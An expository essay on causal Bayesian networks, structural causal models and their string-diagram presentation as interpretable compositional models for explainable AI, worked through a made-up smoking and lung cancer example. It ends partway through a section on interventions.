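# Causal models as interpretable compositional models, and causal intuitions in explainable AI

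## What are causal models, and what does explainable AI want from a model?

A causal model is a mathematical description of cause and effect. It consists of a set of variables, the direct causal relations between them, and a rule for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes. Judea Pearl and his collaborators, along with Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, developed the modern framework over the past four decades. Researchers now use it in fields including health, economics and public policy.

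Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make the workings and outputs of AI models understandable to people. Banks, courts and hospitals use models fitted to data, and often nobody involved can explain the output for a particular applicant, defendant or patient.

If a model were built from causal mechanisms and people understood each one, it might not need a separate explanation. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024), written by researchers at the quantum-computing company Quantinuum, develops this idea in detail. It treats causal models as one kind of compositional model, meaning a model assembled from parts according to a diagram. Judging the proposal requires some vocabulary from both causal modelling and explainable AI.

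### What explainable AI asks for

Typical XAI questions, according to Tull and colleagues, include how a model makes its predictions, why the outcome in some situation was Y and not Z, and whether a specific feature caused the model's decision. These questions already use causal language. People who ask them may want to justify a decision or check it for unfair bias, debug the model, make it more accurate, or learn some science from it. Tull and colleagues think that justifying decisions and checking them for bias motivate most of the work, particularly where the output directly affects someone's life, as in medical diagnosis, lending, bail and university admissions.

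Models are often criticized as "black boxes", a term that covers two different problems. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses it for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that is proprietary. Her example of a proprietary model is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again and whose formula the vendor keeps secret. Tull and colleagues call a model a black box only if we do not know which function it computes, because the parameters are secret or otherwise inaccessible, and opaque if we know the function but cannot make sense of it.

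The difference matters because the remedies differ. Publishing the formula turns a black box into a white box, and if the formula is short, that may be enough. A neural network whose developers have released every weight is already a white box, but it is about as opaque as a model can be. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, likewise observe that complete knowledge of a neural network's low-level components leaves the behaviour of the whole obscure. Much of the literature does not distinguish the two terms. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), for instance, uses "black box" for any model whose internal decision process is opaque to its stakeholders. It adds that opacity is relative to an audience, so one model can be a glass box to its developers but not to its users. Causal models mainly address opacity and do not help when a vendor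 refuses to publish its model.

There are two broad ways to deal with an opaque model. One is to replace it with an intrinsically interpretable model, whose own structure a person can understand. The standard examples are linear models and rule-based models such as decision lists, decision trees and scoring systems. Tull and colleagues remark that the literature never defines intrinsic interpretability precisely, and that even the standard examples qualify only when they are small. A person can read a decision tree with six leaves, for example, but not one with sixty thousand.

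The other way is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains the model after training. Feature attribution, of which LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods, scores each input by its contribution to an output. A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed input for which the model gives a different, specified output. For example, it might show that a rejected loan application would be approved if the applicant's income were slightly higher. Some post-hoc methods are local and explain a single prediction, while others are global and are meant to characterise the whole model. Many only require running the model on chosen inputs and observing the outputs, so they also work on black boxes.

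Most XAI research is post-hoc. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) attributes this to accuracy, since black-box models often outperform interpretable ones, although Rudin denies that the gap is large for tabular data with meaningful features. Post-hoc explanations are approximations. One common method fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour near one input and presents the small model as the explanation. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on such approximations, rather than on the model's own computation, as a limitation that post-hoc methods share, and Rudin's case against these methods rests largely on this limitation.

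Mechanistic interpretability falls between post-hoc and intrinsic interpretability. Researchers try to reverse-engineer a trained network's computation into components that people can understand. They do this after training, so the method is post-hoc, but their goal is closer to that of intrinsic interpretability because they want to explain how the model reaches an output, not only which inputs matter.

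Explainable AI has no agreed definition of "interpretable". Tull and colleagues borrow a division from Zachary Lipton. A model might be interpretable because a person can hold all of it in mind at once (simulatability), because each part of it has an intuitive explanation (decomposability), or because there are guarantees about the training algorithm, for example that it converges to a unique solution (algorithmic transparency). Their work is closest to decomposability, where causal models look most promising. A causal model of a hospital may be far too large for anyone to hold in mind at once, but a nurse could still check each of its mechanisms.

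### Graphs, parents and mechanisms

A causal model is built on a directed graph, which is a finite set of points with arrows between some of them. Each point represents a variable, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. X is then called a parent of Y, and Y a child of X. "Direct" is relative to the variables in the model, since a more detailed model might include a step between X and Y. If no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. In a DAG, no variable causes itself, even indirectly, and the values can be filled in so that causes come before their effects.

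A causal Bayesian network is a DAG of direct causes together with a mechanism for each variable. The mechanism for X is a conditional probability distribution P(X | Pa(X)), where Pa(X) stands for the parents of X. For every combination of values that the parents can take, it gives the probability of each value of X. A variable with no parents has a mechanism too, which is just an ordinary probability distribution. Multiplying all the mechanisms gives the joint distribution over the full set of variables V:

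$$P(V) = \prod_{X \in V} P(X \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X))$$

A distribution that factorises like this satisfies the causal Markov condition. This means that once you know the values of a variable's direct causes, learning about anything other than its effects does not help you predict it.

### Smoking and lung cancer

*Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) repeatedly uses an example about smoking. One version includes tar in the person's lungs as an intermediate step, and another includes the person's age. A simplified version has three variables. B is a background condition, such as a genetic one, S is whether the person smokes, and L is whether they develop lung cancer. Each takes the value 1 for yes or 0 for no. B affects both S and L, and S affects L, so the graph has three arrows: B → S, B → L and S → L.

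The numbers below are made up to keep the arithmetic easy. Half the population has the background condition, so P(B=1) = 0.5. People with the condition are more likely to smoke, with P(S=1 | B=1) = 0.8 and P(S=1 | B=0) = 0.2. Lung cancer has two parents, so its mechanism needs four numbers.

| Smokes (S) | Background condition (B) | P(L=1 given S and B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
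| 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

What is the probability that a randomly chosen person has the condition, smokes and develops lung cancer? The factorisation gives one factor per variable:

$$P(B{=}1, S{=}1, L{=}1) = P(B{=}1)\,P(S{=}1 \mid B{=}1)\,P(L{=}1 \mid S{=}1, B{=}1) = 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.30 = 0.12$$

Or, with a thousand people: 500 have the condition, 400 of those smoke, and 120 of those smokers develop cancer.

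This factorisation can represent any joint distribution over B, S and L. Three yes-or-no variables have eight joint outcomes, hence seven free probabilities, and the mechanisms above also contain seven numbers (one for B, two for S, four for L). The same distribution can also be factorised with every arrow reversed, so that lung cancer comes first and "causes" smoking and the background condition. Observational data on these three variables, in any quantity, therefore fit both graphs equally well.

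A plain Bayesian network uses the same formula and the same kind of graph as a causal one, but only as a compact way to store a probability distribution. A causal Bayesian network adds the claim that each P(X | Pa(X)) describes the process that produces X, and that this process would stay the same if someone altered the process behind another variable. This claim allows a causal model to predict the results of interventions.

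With more variables and relatively fewer arrows, the graph does start to constrain the data. In the version with tar (call it T), smoking causes tar, tar causes cancer, and there is no arrow straight from smoking to cancer, nor any from the background condition to tar. Four yes-or-no variables have fifteen free probabilities, but the mechanisms need only nine numbers. The saving comes from the two missing arrows, and each of them is a substantive claim. For people with the same amount of tar and the same background condition, smoking makes no further difference to their chance of cancer, which saves four numbers. Among smokers, and likewise among non-smokers, the background condition makes no difference to the amount of tar, which saves the other two. Either claim could be false, and somebody who had measured all four variables could find out. Lorenz and Tull in fact treat B as unobserved,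 and then the model's prediction for what one can observe comes from adding up over its values:

$$P(S,T,L) = \sum_{B} P(L \mid T,B)\,P(T \mid S)\,P(S \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Authors also differ over whether to start from the mechanisms or the joint distribution. Lorenz and Tull note that it is perhaps more common to start from the joint distribution and calculate the mechanisms from it as conditional probabilities, but they start from the mechanisms. To see why, suppose that everyone with the background condition in the example smoked, so that P(S=1 | B=1) = 1. The probability of having the condition and not smoking would then be zero. The 0.20 in the third row of the table could not be recovered from the joint distribution, because calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. A model defined by its mechanisms would still include this figure, which a health ministry would need to predict what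 would happen to those people if it got them to stop smoking.

### Structural causal models

In a causal Bayesian network the chance sits inside the mechanisms. Two smokers with the background condition may fare differently, and 0.30 is all the model contains on the subject. A structural causal model takes the chance out and puts it into variables of its own. Each modelled variable X has a function f, which fixes its value exactly given its parents and one extra input U, and each U has a probability distribution. The U's are random background variables. They have no parents, each feeds only one mechanism, and they stand for whatever we don't know about the circumstances. (B is not one of them, despite its name. It is a modelled variable with effects on two others, and it has a U of its own.)

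For lung cancer, we can think of U as a ticket that each person draws from twenty equally likely tickets, numbered 1 to 20. The function then determines whether a person develops cancer from their ticket, whether they smoke, and whether they have the background condition. A smoker develops cancer on tickets 1 to 6 with the condition, and on tickets 1 and 2 without it. A non-smoker develops cancer on tickets 1 to 4 with the condition, and only on ticket 1 without it.

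To get back to the causal Bayesian network, sum out the tickets. For each combination of parent values, add up the probabilities of all the values of U that lead to the outcome in question:

$$P(X{=}x \mid \mathrm{Pa}(X){=}p) = \sum_{u\,:\,f(p,u)=x} P(U{=}u)$$

For a smoker with the condition, six tickets lead to cancer and each has probability 1/20, which gives 0.30. The other three rows are 2/20, 4/20 and 1/20, matching the table. Treating S and B the same way recovers the whole network.

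Conversely, Lorenz and Tull show that every causal Bayesian network arises from some structural causal model, but many different models can give the same network. If the rule is changed so that non-smokers with the condition develop cancer on tickets 17 to 20 instead of 1 to 4, that is still four tickets out of twenty, so the causal Bayesian network is the same. Under the first rule, anyone with the condition who would develop cancer as a non-smoker would also develop it as a smoker, but under the second, some people with the condition would develop cancer as non-smokers and not as smokers. Questions about what would have happened to a particular person therefore need a structural causal model, because the probabilities of L given S and B are the same under both rules.

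A trained neural network normally computes a fixed function of its inputs. Structural causal models also use functions, and Tull and colleagues regard them as the kind of causal model most relevant to studying such networks.

### A model as its own explanation

Rudin writes that inherently interpretable models "provide their own explanations", which are faithful to what the model computes. Tull and colleagues agree and want to extend the idea well beyond short rule lists and sparse linear models. Their reasoning is based on compositionality, which Gauderis and colleagues define as the principle that the meaning of a whole can be derived from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. If compositionality makes a short rule list transparent, it should do the same for other models with meaningful parts that fit together in a known way. Causal models are among Tull and colleagues' main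 candidates. Rudin had already included causality among the kinds of domain structure that an interpretable model might respect.

The smoking example shows some of the appeal of causal models. The model assigns a probability of 0.12 to having the condition, smoking and developing cancer because half the population has the condition, four-fifths of those people smoke, and three in ten of those smokers develop cancer. Multiplying these proportions is the model's own calculation, so the explanation doesn't rely on a second model that approximates the first. A doctor who thinks four-fifths is too high can dispute that number and leave the others alone.

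Some of this appeal comes from the labels. If the variables were renamed N1, N2 and N3, the arithmetic would be unchanged, but it would no longer explain anything to anybody. Tull and colleagues are explicit that people have to supply a causal model's interpretation, and that they may have none for some variables, especially hidden ones. *GFGE* (2026), a framework for organising XAI methods, adds that with any intrinsically interpretable model, someone still has to communicate the relevant result to the person who asked, and that an interpretable model is not necessarily causally valid. The smoking model, for example, is easy to understand, but its numbers are made up. The claim to examine is therefore that a causal model can serve as its own explanation if people understand its variables, its mechanisms and the wiring between them.

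## How is a causal model put together from smaller parts?

A causal Bayesian network usually consists of a graph and a set of probability tables. The tables contain the mechanisms, which have no symbol of their own in the graph. Lorenz and Tull observe that the two parts stay separate in practice. People check the graph to see which calculations it permits, calculate with the probabilities, sometimes change the graph as a result, and have to keep track of how each constrains the other. A string diagram combines both in a single drawing. Wires represent variables, boxes represent mechanisms, and the way the wires connect the boxes represents the causal structure.

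### Wires and boxes

String diagrams are read from bottom to top. In the smoking example, the box for smoking, c_S, has one wire entering at the bottom, for the background condition B, and one leaving at the top, for smoking S. The box for lung cancer, c_L, has two wires entering, S and B, and one leaving, L. The box for the background condition, c_B, has only an output, since nothing in the model causes B. A box without inputs is called a *state*, and in a probabilistic model a state is a probability distribution.

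You can combine boxes in two ways. If the output of one matches the input of another, you can join the wires to run the processes in sequence. You can also draw the boxes side by side to run the processes in parallel, with neither affecting the other. A bare wire also counts as a process, which leaves its variable unchanged.

Drawing processes like this makes some algebra unnecessary. For three processes in sequence, h∘(g∘f) and (h∘g)∘f are drawn as the same three boxes on a line, whereas written formulas require a law to guarantee that the two are equal.

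The rules of category theory make these drawings exact. A category consists of objects, processes between them, and a way to compose two processes when the output of one is the input of the other. The categories needed here also allow processes to be composed in parallel. Sets and the functions between them form a category. Finite sets and the stochastic matrices between them form another, which Tull and colleagues write as **FStoch**, and causal Bayesian networks belong to this category.

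A stochastic matrix is a table of conditional probabilities with one column for each input value, and each column adds up to 1. If "yes" comes before "no", the boxes for the background condition and for smoking are

$$c_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c_S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Running them in sequence means multiplying the matrices:

$$c_S\, c_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \\ 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

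So half the population smokes. The multiplication sums over both values of B, the wire between the two boxes. In **FStoch**, joining two boxes by a wire always means summing over the wire's values. For boxes in parallel, the probabilities multiply without a sum.

### Copying and discarding

This product is correct, but the only B wire goes into the smoking box, and the lung cancer box also takes B as an input. String diagrams therefore include a copying process, drawn as a dot with one wire entering and two leaving. Its matrix entries are 1 when all three wires carry the same value and 0 otherwise.

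Copying a random value is different from drawing it twice. Suppose we connected one c_B box to the smoking box and a separate c_B box to the lung cancer box. The tables would be the same, but the diagram would determine whether someone smokes from their own background condition and whether they develop cancer from another person's. The probability of smoking and developing cancer would be 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.10. With a copied wire it is 0.13, as the full calculation below shows, and the extra 0.03 is due to the common cause.

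The other special process is discarding, which ends a wire. In **FStoch**, discarding is a row of ones, so discarding a variable means summing over its values, which statisticians call marginalising. Copying a wire and then discarding one copy leaves a plain wire. If you discard every output of a box, you can delete the box and discard its inputs instead. For matrices, this rule holds because the columns add up to 1. Tull and colleagues call any process that satisfies the rule a channel.

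A category with copying and discarding is called a *cd-category*, short for copy-discard. If all its processes are channels, it is also a *Markov category*. Most of the literature on this approach uses one or the other.

### Turning a graph into a diagram

Before translating a graph, we have to choose the outputs, which are the variables whose values the model should report. The rest are hidden. We then translate the graph as follows.

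1. For each variable, draw a box with one output wire for the variable itself and one input wire for each of its parents.
2. Copy the output wire so that there is one for each child, and one extra if the variable is an output of the model.
3. Connect each child's copy to that child's box, and run the extra copy to the top of the page.

A hidden variable gets no extra copy, and if it has no children, its wire ends in a discard. You could also give every hidden variable an extra copy and discard it immediately. The two diagrams are equal by the rule for discarding one of two copies.

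Let S and L be outputs, and let B be hidden. B has two children, so it needs two copies. S has one child and is also an output, so it needs two copies as well. L has no children, and its single wire goes to the top.

```
  S         L
  |         |
  |       [c_L]
  |       |   |
  +---o---+   |
      |       |
    [c_S]     |
      |       |
      +---o---+
          |
        [c_B]
```

As a formula, which runs from right to left as the drawing runs from bottom to top, this is

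$$(\mathrm{id}_S \otimes c_L)\circ(\mathrm{copy}_S \otimes \mathrm{id}_B)\circ(c_S \otimes \mathrm{id}_B)\circ \mathrm{copy}_B \circ c_B$$

where ∘ means "after", ⊗ means "next to", and id is a bare wire.

Now we can put the numbers in. After c_B and the lower dot, there are two B wires that always agree, and both are yes with probability 0.5. Running the smoking box on the left-hand copy gives a joint distribution over S and B. In the order yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes, no-no, its entries are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The lung cancer box has one column for each of these four combinations:

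$$c_L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.30 & 0.10 & 0.20 & 0.05 \\ 0.70 & 0.90 & 0.80 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagram copies S before using it, so the result gives separate probabilities for smokers and non-smokers. The probability of smoking and developing cancer is 0.30 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.13. The probability of not smoking and developing cancer is 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.04. The remaining probability is 0.37 for smokers without cancer and 0.46 for non-smokers without cancer.

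The same thing works for any tables. Written out in full, the diagram is a sum over the values on every piece of wire inside it. A copying dot multiplies a term by 0 unless its three wires agree, so the only terms left are those in which B has a single value throughout, and likewise S. They add up to

$$P(S,L) = \sum_B P(L \mid S,B)\,P(S \mid B)\,P(B)$$

If B is also an output, no variables are summed over, and the diagram equals P(B) P(S | B) P(L | S, B), the factorisation that defines the causal Markov condition.

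Lorenz and Tull call the diagrams that this procedure produces *network diagrams*. They contain only single-output boxes, copying dots and discards. Two wires carry the same label only if copying dots connect them, and no label occurs twice among the model's outputs or among the inputs of one box. The graph can be recovered by replacing each box with a point and drawing an arrow wherever the output of one box enters another. Lorenz and Tull prove that this reverses the procedure, so a directed acyclic graph with chosen outputs and a network diagram without inputs contain the same information.

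They also cannot contain loops. Pavlovic and Pavlovic (2019), in *Causality and deceit*, use the centrifugal governor of a steam engine to show why this can be a problem. When the engine speeds up, the governor opens a valve, steam escapes, the pressure falls, and the engine slows down. Each step is ordinary physical causation, but the effect acts back on its own cause. A Bayesian network can model this only by adding time and unrolling the loop into successive stages.

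String diagrams handle such unrolling quite well if the same box may occur more than once, which *The d-Separation Criterion in Categorical Probability* (Fritz and Klingler, 2023) allows. Its example is a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The diagram is a chain of identical boxes. An ordinary causal graph of the same process would have a point for each state and action, and would need a separate statement that the mechanism never changes.

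### The definition of a compositional model

The shape of the smoking diagram doesn't depend on the seven probabilities, so the same diagram could be used for a country with different probability tables. Tull and colleagues build this separation between diagram and probabilities into their definition of a compositional model, which they take from categorical logic. The model has three parts.

- The *signature* lists the variables and the generators. A generator is an abstract box, with a name and with specified input and output variables but no numbers yet. The signature may also list equations that certain diagrams must satisfy. All the diagrams that you can draw with these variables and generators form the *structure category*.
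- The *semantics category* is the supply of concrete processes, for example stochastic matrices or functions.
- The *representation* is a functor from the structure category to the semantics category. A functor is a map between categories that preserves composition. Here it also has to send parallel boxes to parallel processes, copying to copying, and discarding to discarding.

For the smoking model, the signature has the variables B, S and L, the generators c_B, c_S and c_L, and no equations. The semantics category is **FStoch**. The functor assigns the set {yes, no} to each wire and one of the three matrices above to each box. After that there are no choices left, because preserving composition means that

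$$[\![\, c_S \circ c_B \,]\!] = [\![\, c_S \,]\!]\,[\![\, c_B \,]\!]$$

where the double brackets stand for the concrete process that the functor assigns. The same goes for every larger diagram. This is compositionality in an exact form, since the parts and their arrangement fix the whole.

The structure category also contains diagrams other than the model's own. For example, suppose twins share the background condition B but are otherwise independent. To find the probability that both smoke, we copy B and connect each copy to its own smoking box. This gives 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34, using only numbers already in the model. For two strangers, the probability is 0.25.

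In this vocabulary, a causal model is a compositional model of a network diagram whose boxes all stand for channels. It is a causal Bayesian network if the semantics category is **FStoch**, but other categories are possible. Fritz and Klingler describe one in which each entry records only whether an outcome is possible. A doctor who knew which combinations of conditions can occur, but not how often, could still use the same diagram. Quantum processes are harder to fit, because the category that Tull and colleagues use for them has discarding but no copying. Lorenz and Tull note that the existing framework for quantum causal models still has no equally complete presentation in diagrams, for reasons they suspect are conceptually deep.

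The definition of a compositional model is very broad. Tull and colleagues show that decision trees, neural networks and transformers (the architecture behind current language models) all satisfy it. It doesn't require that the wires represent causes or that anyone understand the boxes.

### Taking the chance out of the boxes

A structural causal model has its own kind of network diagram. Each random box c_X opens up into a deterministic box f_X and a background wire U_X, which comes from a small state λ_X holding the distribution of U_X:

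$$c_X = f_X \circ (\mathrm{id} \otimes \lambda_X)$$

The smoking model then has six boxes. For lung cancer, λ_L is the draw from twenty equally likely tickets, and f_L is the rule that determines who develops cancer. For smoking, five tickets are enough. People with the background condition smoke on tickets 1 to 4 and people without it only on ticket 1. As a matrix, f_S has ten columns, five for people with the condition followed by five for people without it:

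$$f_S = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1&0&1&0&0&0&0 \\ 0&0&0&0&1&0&1&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every column contains a single 1, so the condition and the ticket together determine the output. If each ticket has probability 1/5, the first five columns average to 0.8 and 0.2, and the last five to 0.2 and 0.8, which is the original c_S. The background condition needs only a fair coin and a box that outputs the result unchanged.

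A deterministic process can also be defined using only diagrams, as one where running it once and copying the output is the same as copying the inputs and running it twice. The random smoking box fails this test. If you run it once and copy the result, the two copies always agree, because they describe one person. If you copy the background condition and run the box twice, you get two people with the same condition, who agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The function f_S passes because its copied inputs include the ticket, so both runs always give the same result. Since the definition uses only boxes and copying, it applies in any cd-category. Lorenz and Tull use it to define functional causal models, which generalize structural causal models.

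They also use it to explain why mechanisms should have only one output each. You can always split a function with two outputs into two single-output functions, each taking a copy of the inputs. You generally can't do this with a random process, because its outputs may be correlated in ways the inputs don't explain. So if you think that causal relations are functions underneath and that chance reflects only our ignorance, you can always split a two-output mechanism into single-output ones.

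Fritz and Klingler take a more liberal line and let boxes have several outputs. One of their examples has a single box that produces Z₁ and Z₂ together, after which Z₁ affects X and Z₂ affects Y, so that

$$P(X,Y,Z_1,Z_2) = P(X \mid Z_1)\,P(Y \mid Z_2)\,P(Z_1,Z_2)$$

In an ordinary graph, one would add a hidden common cause of Z₁ and Z₂. Both versions allow the same distributions here, so the choice between them depends on whether one thinks every correlation has a further cause.

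### Models with inputs

If we delete the box c_B from the smoking diagram and let the B wire enter from below, we get an *open causal model*, in which some variables are inputs and have no mechanism. Inputs can't have parents, but they can also be outputs. A complete model in **FStoch** gives a probability distribution, while an open one gives a conditional distribution, here P(S, L | B). The probability of smoking and developing cancer is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 for people with the condition and 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02 for people without it. If we reconnect c_B, these average to 0.13.

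Lorenz and Tull show that open models form a category, in which you compose two models by connecting the outputs of one to the inputs of the other. For example, a survey team might build a model of who smokes and a hospital a model of who develops lung cancer, and somebody else could join the two. The survey team would have to keep the background condition B as an output, because the hospital's lung cancer box takes B as an input.

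An open causal model is *deterministic* if all its boxes are. You can make one from a structural causal model by removing the λ states, so that the background wires become inputs. Given values for these inputs, the rest of the model is a fixed calculation. Tull and colleagues point out that a neural network, drawn as the graph of its computations, has the same form.

### Where the approach came from

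Lorenz and Tull trace the approach back to Bob Coecke and Robert Spekkens, who drew Bayesian inference as string diagrams but used more mathematical structure than later work needed. The translation from causal graphs to diagrams first appeared in *Causal Theories*, Fong's (2013) Oxford master's thesis. In it, each graph generates its own category of diagrams, which Fong called its causal theory. Interpreting the theory in different categories gives different kinds of model.

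Fong studied Bayesian networks. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, added explicitly causal operations. They strictly separated syntax (the diagrams) from semantics (the stochastic matrices), connected the two with a functor, and represented an intervention as a change to the diagram. Their main example was also about smoking and cancer with a common cause. From it they derived simple sufficient conditions for calculating the effect of an intervention.

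Meanwhile, Jacobs, Tobias Fritz and others were working out how much of probability theory follows from copying and discarding alone. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) used their results to derive a generic form of the do-calculus, Pearl's set of rules for reasoning about interventions. Its proofs rely on four basic changes to a diagram. Three rearrange or remove copies, and the fourth deletes a box whose outputs are all discarded.

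Fritz and Klingler applied the same tools to *d-separation*, the standard test for which independences a causal graph implies. Usually, you trace the paths between two variables and check the direction of the arrows along each. In their version, you discard the variables that aren't part of the question, cut the wires of the variables whose values you know, and check whether the two variables are still connected.

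In the smoking model with tar, we can test whether smoking makes any further difference to cancer, given the amount of tar and the background condition, by cutting the wires for tar and the condition. The smoking wire still joins the smoking box to the tar box, but nothing connects either of them to the lung cancer box, so smoking makes no further difference. To test whether the condition affects tar among people who all smoke, we discard cancer, which deletes the lung cancer box, and cut the smoking wire. Nothing then connects the condition to tar, so it has no effect. These are the two independence claims that came from the missing arrows in the graph.

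Fritz and Klingler prove that a distribution fits a causal structure exactly when it has all the independences that this test finds. One proof covers discrete variables, continuous variables, and variables whose values are only classed as possible or impossible. But they define the test only for variables that are outputs, and say that they cannot handle hidden variables in general. Applying the test to the tar model therefore requires measuring the background condition.

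Lorenz and Tull consider these earlier efforts fragmented, either very formal or limited to part of the theory of causal models. They try to cover the whole theory for a wider audience. They introduce open causal models and very general interventions, and treat counterfactuals in diagrams. They also add a *normalisation box*, a dashed frame around part of a diagram that rescales the probabilities inside to add up to 1. This lets a reader condition on evidence within the diagram, which the set-up of Jacobs and colleagues did not allow.

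### What the diagram adds

The diagram changes how one works with the model, but for ordinary probabilities on finite sets it adds no expressive power. Lorenz and Tull prove that a causal Bayesian network is the same thing as a network diagram interpreted in **FStoch**, so anyone who prefers graphs and sums can keep using them.

A single object now contains both the mechanisms and the causal structure, so changing it changes both. Models with inputs also fit naturally, though the traditional literature seldom uses them. We can also calculate by redrawing the diagram. Suppose we only want to know how many people smoke. If we discard L, the lung cancer box disappears. Its two input wires now end in discards, and each was one of two copies, so the copying dots disappear too. This leaves c_B followed by c_S, which we already know gives one half. The same argument with sums takes only a couple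 of lines, so the gain is slight for three variables. It grows with longer derivations, where keeping track of the indices is most of the work.

Lorenz and Tull argue that a good language for causal models is worth having even though standard algorithms already solve many problems of causal inference. They say the history of science shows how much a good language helps progress and understanding, and that practitioners sometimes want to reason through an example on paper. They add that an easy notation would help if causal models are one day to be part of every scientific education, perhaps even at school.

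This is a reasonable answer, but it concerns people, not computation. Much of Lorenz and Tull's computational work translates existing methods into diagrams. Their algorithms for counterfactuals, for instance, restate existing ones in a form they consider more straightforward. They hope diagrams will help with teaching, but they don't compare students who learned from diagrams with students who learned from graphs. Ordinary causal graphs are popular because they are easy to read, so it isn't obvious that diagrams would teach better. The better reply to the sceptic may be that a proof by redrawing holds in every category that obeys the rules it uses, whereas an algorithm for discrete variables has to be justified again for continuous ones.

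A more basic doubt applies to both graphs and diagrams. Pavlovic and Pavlovic remark that a sceptic could find a causal diagram between cause and effect no better justified than Kant's synthetic a priori judgements, claims about the world that supposedly need no support from experience. Notation alone can't resolve this doubt. The smoking graph with every arrow reversed also has a network diagram, and redrawing it can't show that the causes are the wrong way round.

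## What can be computed once the structure counts as causal?

Suppose a survey records only whether people smoke and whether they have lung cancer, and its results match the smoking model. Half of the people smoke, 13% smoke and have cancer, and 4% have cancer but don't smoke.

At least three causal structures fit these figures exactly. Smoking might cause cancer, with no common cause of the two. Cancer might cause smoking, perhaps because its early symptoms lead people to smoke. Or a background condition might contribute to both while smoking also raises the risk of cancer, as in the smoking model. These structures imply different cancer rates if everybody smoked. In the first, 26% of the population would develop cancer, the same rate as among today's smokers. In the second, the rate would stay at 17%. In the smoking model, it would be 20%, as calculated below.

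Calling a structure causal therefore makes a claim beyond the distribution itself. Tull and colleagues note that you can formally intervene on any Bayesian network, but that the result will generally have nothing to do with the process behind the data unless the network's structure is causal.

### Autonomy

Treating the structure as causal adds the claim that its mechanisms are *autonomous*, so one can change while the others stay the same. If a law stopped everyone from smoking, half the population would still have the background condition, and non-smokers with the condition would still develop cancer with probability 0.20.

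In the formalism, changing one box in a diagram leaves the others alone by definition. Lorenz and Tull stress that being able to do the same to the real process is a further assumption. This assumption fails if, for example, people who can't smoke start chewing tobacco instead. The law then also changes the risk of cancer among non-smokers, and the figures 0.20 and 0.05 no longer apply. A modeller could fix this by adding chewing tobacco as a variable. Lorenz and Tull accordingly mention another way to state the assumption: we can choose our variables so that their mechanisms are autonomous.

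Philosophers call a closely related principle *modularity*, and they disagree about whether causation always involves it. In *Modularity*, Nancy Cartwright argues against Pearl, Daniel Hausman, James Woodward and others that there can be causality without modularity. In her subtitle, *It Can—and Generally Does—Fail*, she makes the stronger claim that modularity generally fails.

A toy weather house shows how modularity could fail. A little man and a little woman stand at opposite ends of a rod. A strand that twists with the humidity turns the rod, so that the man comes out in wet weather and the woman in dry. Humidity causes both positions, so the obvious graph has an arrow from humidity to each figure's position. Holding the man still would also stop the woman, because the same rod carries out both mechanisms, but the graph implies that she would still respond to the weather. One could reply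 that the toy has only one variable, the angle of the rod. This preserves modularity, but makes it a condition on how we describe the toy.

Hausman and Woodward defend the causal Markov condition by starting from the idea that people can use causes to manipulate their effects. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999), they argue that the condition is implicit in this idea, so anyone who gives up the condition must also give up this view of causation. Their argument connects the two through the principle of modularity. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they add that violations of the condition would also conflict with widely shared expectations, such as that correlations don't arise spontaneously.

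The argument ran into trouble. After Cartwright published comments on it, Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceded that she had exposed gaps and rebuilt its central part. They continued to dispute what she said about causes that act by chance and have by-products. Imagine a cause that works only some of the time and gives off a by-product exactly when it works. Even among cases where the cause is present, the effect and the by-product remain correlated, which the Markov condition forbids. (In a diagram, this would be one of the random boxes with two outputs that Lorenz and Tull avoid.)

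Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that the proof is invalid. She also denied that its premise is about manipulation. On her reading, the premise is only that a relation which passes a certain kind of test is causal, which doesn't imply that every causal relation would pass. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also argues that the proof is invalid, and that its conclusion is substantially weaker than the Markov condition. According to that paper, a reformulated version of modularity would make the proof valid, but the repaired proof would probably not offer much new insight.

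A modeller does not need to settle whether modularity holds for all causal relations, because the calculations below need autonomy only for the mechanisms in the model at hand. Modularity may hold for smoking and cancer even if it fails elsewhere. A particular graph may also contain badly chosen variables, even if modularity holds for every causal relation. But if Cartwright is right, showing that every arrow stands for a real cause does not establish autonomy, and the modeller has to argue for it separately.

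### Replacing a box

An *intervention* replaces the mechanism of one or more variables and keeps the rest of the model. The simplest kind is the *do-intervention*. In the smoking model, do(S=1) removes the smoking box c_S and puts the fixed value "smokes" in its place. The background condition no longer has any influence on smoking, so the wire from B to the old box disappears. Copying a fixed value just gives the same fixed value twice, so we can draw it separately for each place that needs it:

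```
  S         L
  |         |
  |       [c_L]
  |       |   |
[S=1]   [S=1] |
              |
            [c_B]
```

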